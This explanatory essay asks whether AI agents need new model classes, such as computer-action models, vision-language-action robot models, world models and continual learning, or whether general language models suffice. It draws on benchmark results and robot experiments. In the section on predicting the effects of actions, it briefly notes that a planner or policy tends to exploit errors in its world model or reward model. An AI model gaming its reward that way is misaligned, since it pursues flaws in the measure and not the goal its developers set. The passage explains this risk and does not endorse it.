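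This LAM is a fine-tuned language model with Mistral's architecture and pretraining, and it outputs function calls as text. Wang and colleagues' "task-plan pretraining" is supervised fine-tuning on a small dataset. Other computer-use models have a similar origin. UI-TARS, which learned from labelled tutorial videos in an earlier experiment, is a fine-tuned version of the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, according to *Training for Computer Use*.

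The experiment supports training a small model for a narrow job. A company that edits thousands of Word documents a day might prefer a model that takes a third of the time, even if a larger one completes slightly more tasks. But the experiment gives little reason to expect the same model to handle refunds.

### Pretraining on screen recordings

A more radical proposal is to pretrain on actions from the start. Text can explain how to use a design program, but it leaves out most of the hand movements. The web holds millions of hours of video of people editing films, writing code and playing games. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* argues that a general computer agent needs data on this scale, just as GPT-3 needed a huge amount of text. By the company's count, the largest open dataset of labelled computer use contained less than 20 hours of video.

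Its model, FDM-1, extends the method that Baker and colleagues used for Minecraft. The company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings and used it to label 11 million hours of screen video with keypresses and mouse movements. It then trained FDM-1 to predict the actions in part of that video. FDM-1 does not start from a language model or write out any reasoning before it acts.

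Two design choices make this practical. One is a new video encoder, the component that turns frames into tokens. Standard Intelligence reports that existing vision-language models use a million tokens on one minute of screen video at 30 frames a second, or about 560 per frame. Its encoder fits an hour and 40 minutes into the same number of tokens, at fewer than six per frame. The model can therefore use information that appeared on screen an hour earlier.

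The other choice is how to represent mouse movements. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the pointer can move between frames in more than 8 million ways. FDM-1 splits each movement into a horizontal and a vertical part and puts each part into one of 49 bins, which leaves 2,401 combinations. The bins are narrow for small movements, where a few pixels matter, and wide for large ones.

This design suits continuous work such as rotating a 3D object, where pausing to process a screenshot before each action is too slow. In the Word test, GPT-4o took 19 seconds per step with screenshots. The system that runs FDM-1 takes 11 milliseconds to capture the screen and return an action.

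The company also tested whether skills learned on screens carry over to driving. It fine-tuned FDM-1 on less than an hour of driving data, in which the driver steered through a web page. At each moment the model had to predict whether the driver would press left, right or nothing. FDM-1 began with 50% accuracy, well above a version with the video encoder but no pretraining on internet video, and it improved faster than that version with more data. After fine-tuning, FDM-1 steered a real car around a block in San Francisco.

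Pretraining on recordings evidently taught FDM-1 something that transfers. But 50% is hard to interpret without knowing how often drivers press no keys, since a model that always predicted "nothing" might do as well on a straight road. Predicting which keys a driver will press is also easier than driving, because the model's own mistakes don't affect what it sees next.

FDM-1 has new pretraining data, new outputs and a partly new architecture, so it has a much better claim than Microsoft's LAM to be a new class. But its training is still behaviour cloning, so it learns what people did but not why. Giving up a language model's knowledge is also a drawback for a refund agent, which has to understand a complaint before any mouse movement is useful. Training on the automatically labelled videos beat training on contractors' recordings for mouse control, but FDM-1 improved more slowly at typing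 and verbal tasks.

Standard Intelligence doesn't compare FDM-1 with language-model agents on the same tasks. It says such agents can't handle computer-aided design, but general models have since been used for it. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a car transmission that GPT-6 Astra modelled in the design program FreeCAD.

### Models that output robot movements

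The case for special models is stronger for robots, because written descriptions contain very little about force and balance. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs movements for the robot. Developers usually start from a model pretrained on images and text, then train it to imitate demonstrations by people operating robots.

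OpenVLA, which Moo Jin Kim and colleagues released in 2024, shows how a language model can produce movements. It divides the range of each part of a movement, such as the distance the gripper travels to the left or right, into 256 intervals and treats each interval as a token. If the range is 10 centimetres, each interval is about 0.4 millimetres wide. Kim and colleagues built OpenVLA from the language model Llama 2 and trained it on 970,000 robot demonstrations. It has 7 billion parameters, and its success rate across 29 tasks was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, an earlier vision-language-action model with 55 billion parameters.

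The case for VLAs is that robot data contains information that images and text lack. *Physical AI* notes that training on captioned images helps a robot recognise a cup but doesn't determine how accurately it can locate one, and that a picture leaves the cup's mass and friction uncertain. A person who lifts hundreds of cups with a robot arm supplies examples of how to grip them.

A VLA of this kind keeps most of the language model but changes the outputs and adds a training stage with new robot data. The dispute with supporters of general models is therefore about whether the robot training is necessary, since both sides accept that language pretraining is useful.

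### Models that predict the effects of actions

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that predicting text can't give a machine an adequate understanding of the physical world, and that an agent needs a world model, which predicts the result of each possible action. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that develops such models.

A world model first turns the current observation into a list of numbers, z. It then predicts how an action a would change those numbers:

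predicted z at step t + 1 = f(z at step t, a at step t)

To plan, the agent tries many sequences of actions inside the model. It chooses the sequence whose predicted end is closest to the goal:

best actions = those that minimise the distance between predicted z at the end and z of the goal

The agent carries out the first action, observes the real result and plans again. LeCun favours predicting these numbers rather than every pixel, so that the model can ignore irrelevant details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

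Researchers at Meta tested the idea with V-JEPA 2 in 2025. They pretrained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then used about 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it how a robot's actions change a scene. Given photographs of the goal, it controlled robot arms in two laboratories absent from its training data. It picked up and placed objects successfully in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. This is impressive for so little robot data, though the tasks were short and the goals were easy to photograph.

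Prediction would be valuable in the refund task because a wrong refund may be impossible to reverse. An agent with an accurate model of the payment system could predict that its chosen refund would leave both duplicate charges in place, and choose a different one before any money moved. But if the model is inaccurate, a planner that searches thousands of action sequences will tend to find those that the model wrongly predicts will succeed, much as a policy finds the errors in a reward model.

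Prediction doesn't require a new class of model either. Developers usually leave the environment's tokens out of the loss when they train an agent, so that training stage doesn't teach it to predict what the payment system will return. They could include those tokens without changing the architecture. An agent can also write down what it expects an action to do and compare that with the result.

In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) builds this kind of comparison into robot skills. In one method, PACTS, each learned skill outputs its movements and their expected effects, with the effects expressed as true-or-false statements. A skill for picking up a book might predict that the robot will be holding the book and the book will no longer be on the table. A planner can then combine skills whose effects fit together, monitor progress and replan when something goes wrong.

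### How far general models have come on software

Supporters of general models can point to rapid progress without any of these changes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

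This is strong evidence against LeCun's argument that a model generating one token at a time must go wrong more often as its output gets longer. The argument uses the same calculation as the earlier 100-step example, which assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent. Suppose a 27-hour task takes an agent 1,000 steps. If each step had a 1% chance of ruining the task, the agent would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. Succeeding half the time requires lowering that chance to about 0.07%, which agents can do by making fewer mistakes or repairing more of them.

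The exact number of hours is much less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62 hours.

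Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A horizon measured on checkable tasks may not apply to ordinary work either. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from converting benchmark scores into hours, and the internal tasks were not a controlled test. But a gap this large suggests messy work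 is much harder for these models than a well-defined task of the same length.

METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. The models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness fits how developers now train agents, since outcome rewards are easiest to use where a program can check the answer. Better rewards might be enough to correct it, and none of the new classes of model is an obvious remedy. FDM-1, for example, would learn from recordings of people designing evaluations, with no information about which designs turned out to be useful.

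### General models controlling robots

Until recently, robotics seemed the clearest case for special models. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models controlled it through the kind of software that coding agents use. Each model attempted ten tasks, with ten scored episodes per task and a different room, lighting and layout in every episode.

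GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor, and these three tasks accounted for 30 of its successes. All the models could walk to a goal reliably, but they mostly failed at handling household objects. Only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts across all the models, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

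Results on real robots are also improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

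General models now also lead in direct rankings. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks into one index, and language models take the top two places, ahead of every architecture designed for robots. The paper puts the top model's odds of beating π0, a well-known vision-language-action model, at 104 to 1. On precision tasks, the leading system made no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, but its odds of success rose 21-fold in the next three months.

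These rankings show that a separate class of robot model is no longer necessary for leading performance on these benchmarks. They don't show that robot data is useless, because developers of closed models publish little about their training data, and outsiders can't tell how much robot video or simulated practice it includes.

The choice of outputs can matter as much as the choice of model. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested two ways of connecting GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot. When Astra read a description of the scene and chose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25% of attempts on a simple test. When it used camera images and directed the movements itself, it succeeded in 90% of attempts on a harder test, where a conventional control program succeeded in 30%. Astra did better the second way because it could see more and had more freedom to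 act.

### Speed and touch

General models are still slow for direct physical control. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra control a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second. The robot kept going for only five seconds because the model couldn't respond fast enough. With robot arms, Astra instead decides where the gripper should go, and separate software calculates the joint angles. So the evidence that general models suffice is mostly about high-level decisions, in systems that also have a fast, specialised controller.

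Tasks that require careful contact are also difficult. In the same article, Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. The slot leaves little room for error, and a camera gives little indication of how hard the piece is pressing against the edge. VLA developers hope to teach this kind of skill through demonstrations, although the later gains on precision tasks suggest that general models may acquire much of it anyway.

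Cost could keep specialised models in use even if general ones are more capable. Toropov paid about $5 per episode to run Astra as a robot's controller. At that price, running the model for a robot that handled 100 objects a day, one per episode, would cost about $500 a day. A developer could use the expensive model to produce successful runs and then train a small, fast model to imitate them, as Microsoft did with its LAM.

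### Learning on the job

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn continuously from experience. Of the five changes, this is the one today's agents most clearly lack. An employee who learns on Monday that a payment system requires a dispute record will remember it on Tuesday, but a language model with fixed parameters won't unless something outside the model stores the lesson.

*Physical AI* separates three processes that people often call learning. New observations can change an agent's next action, a memory can store records or skills for later, and training can change the model's parameters. Only training would require a model that keeps changing after release.

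Memory can help an agent considerably without any change to its parameters. In the humanoid test, each model had five practice episodes per task, and Artificial Analysis kept only the notes and code the model wrote. Every scored episode began with a copy of those files and the original parameters. 机器之心 also describes an experiment by Wenli Xiao of Carnegie Mellon University, in which GPT-6 Astra received one video of a person doing a new task and then, with no additional training, did it with a robot arm on the first try.

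A note would probably be enough for a rule like the one about dispute records, but some skills are harder to write down. Someone can write a note instructing a robot to grip a plate gently, but the robot might learn exactly how gently from hundreds of attempts, in a way that no description captures. Notes also accumulate, and an agent with thousands of them has to find the right one when it needs it.

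Changing the parameters could store such skills, but new training can damage earlier abilities. For example, training a model to imitate household chores lowered its score on science questions. The changed model is also no longer the one its developers tested, so *Physical AI* recommends validating new parameters before releasing them to a robot. If 1,000 shops each had an agent that learned from its own customers, someone would have to check 1,000 different models and recheck each one whenever it changed.
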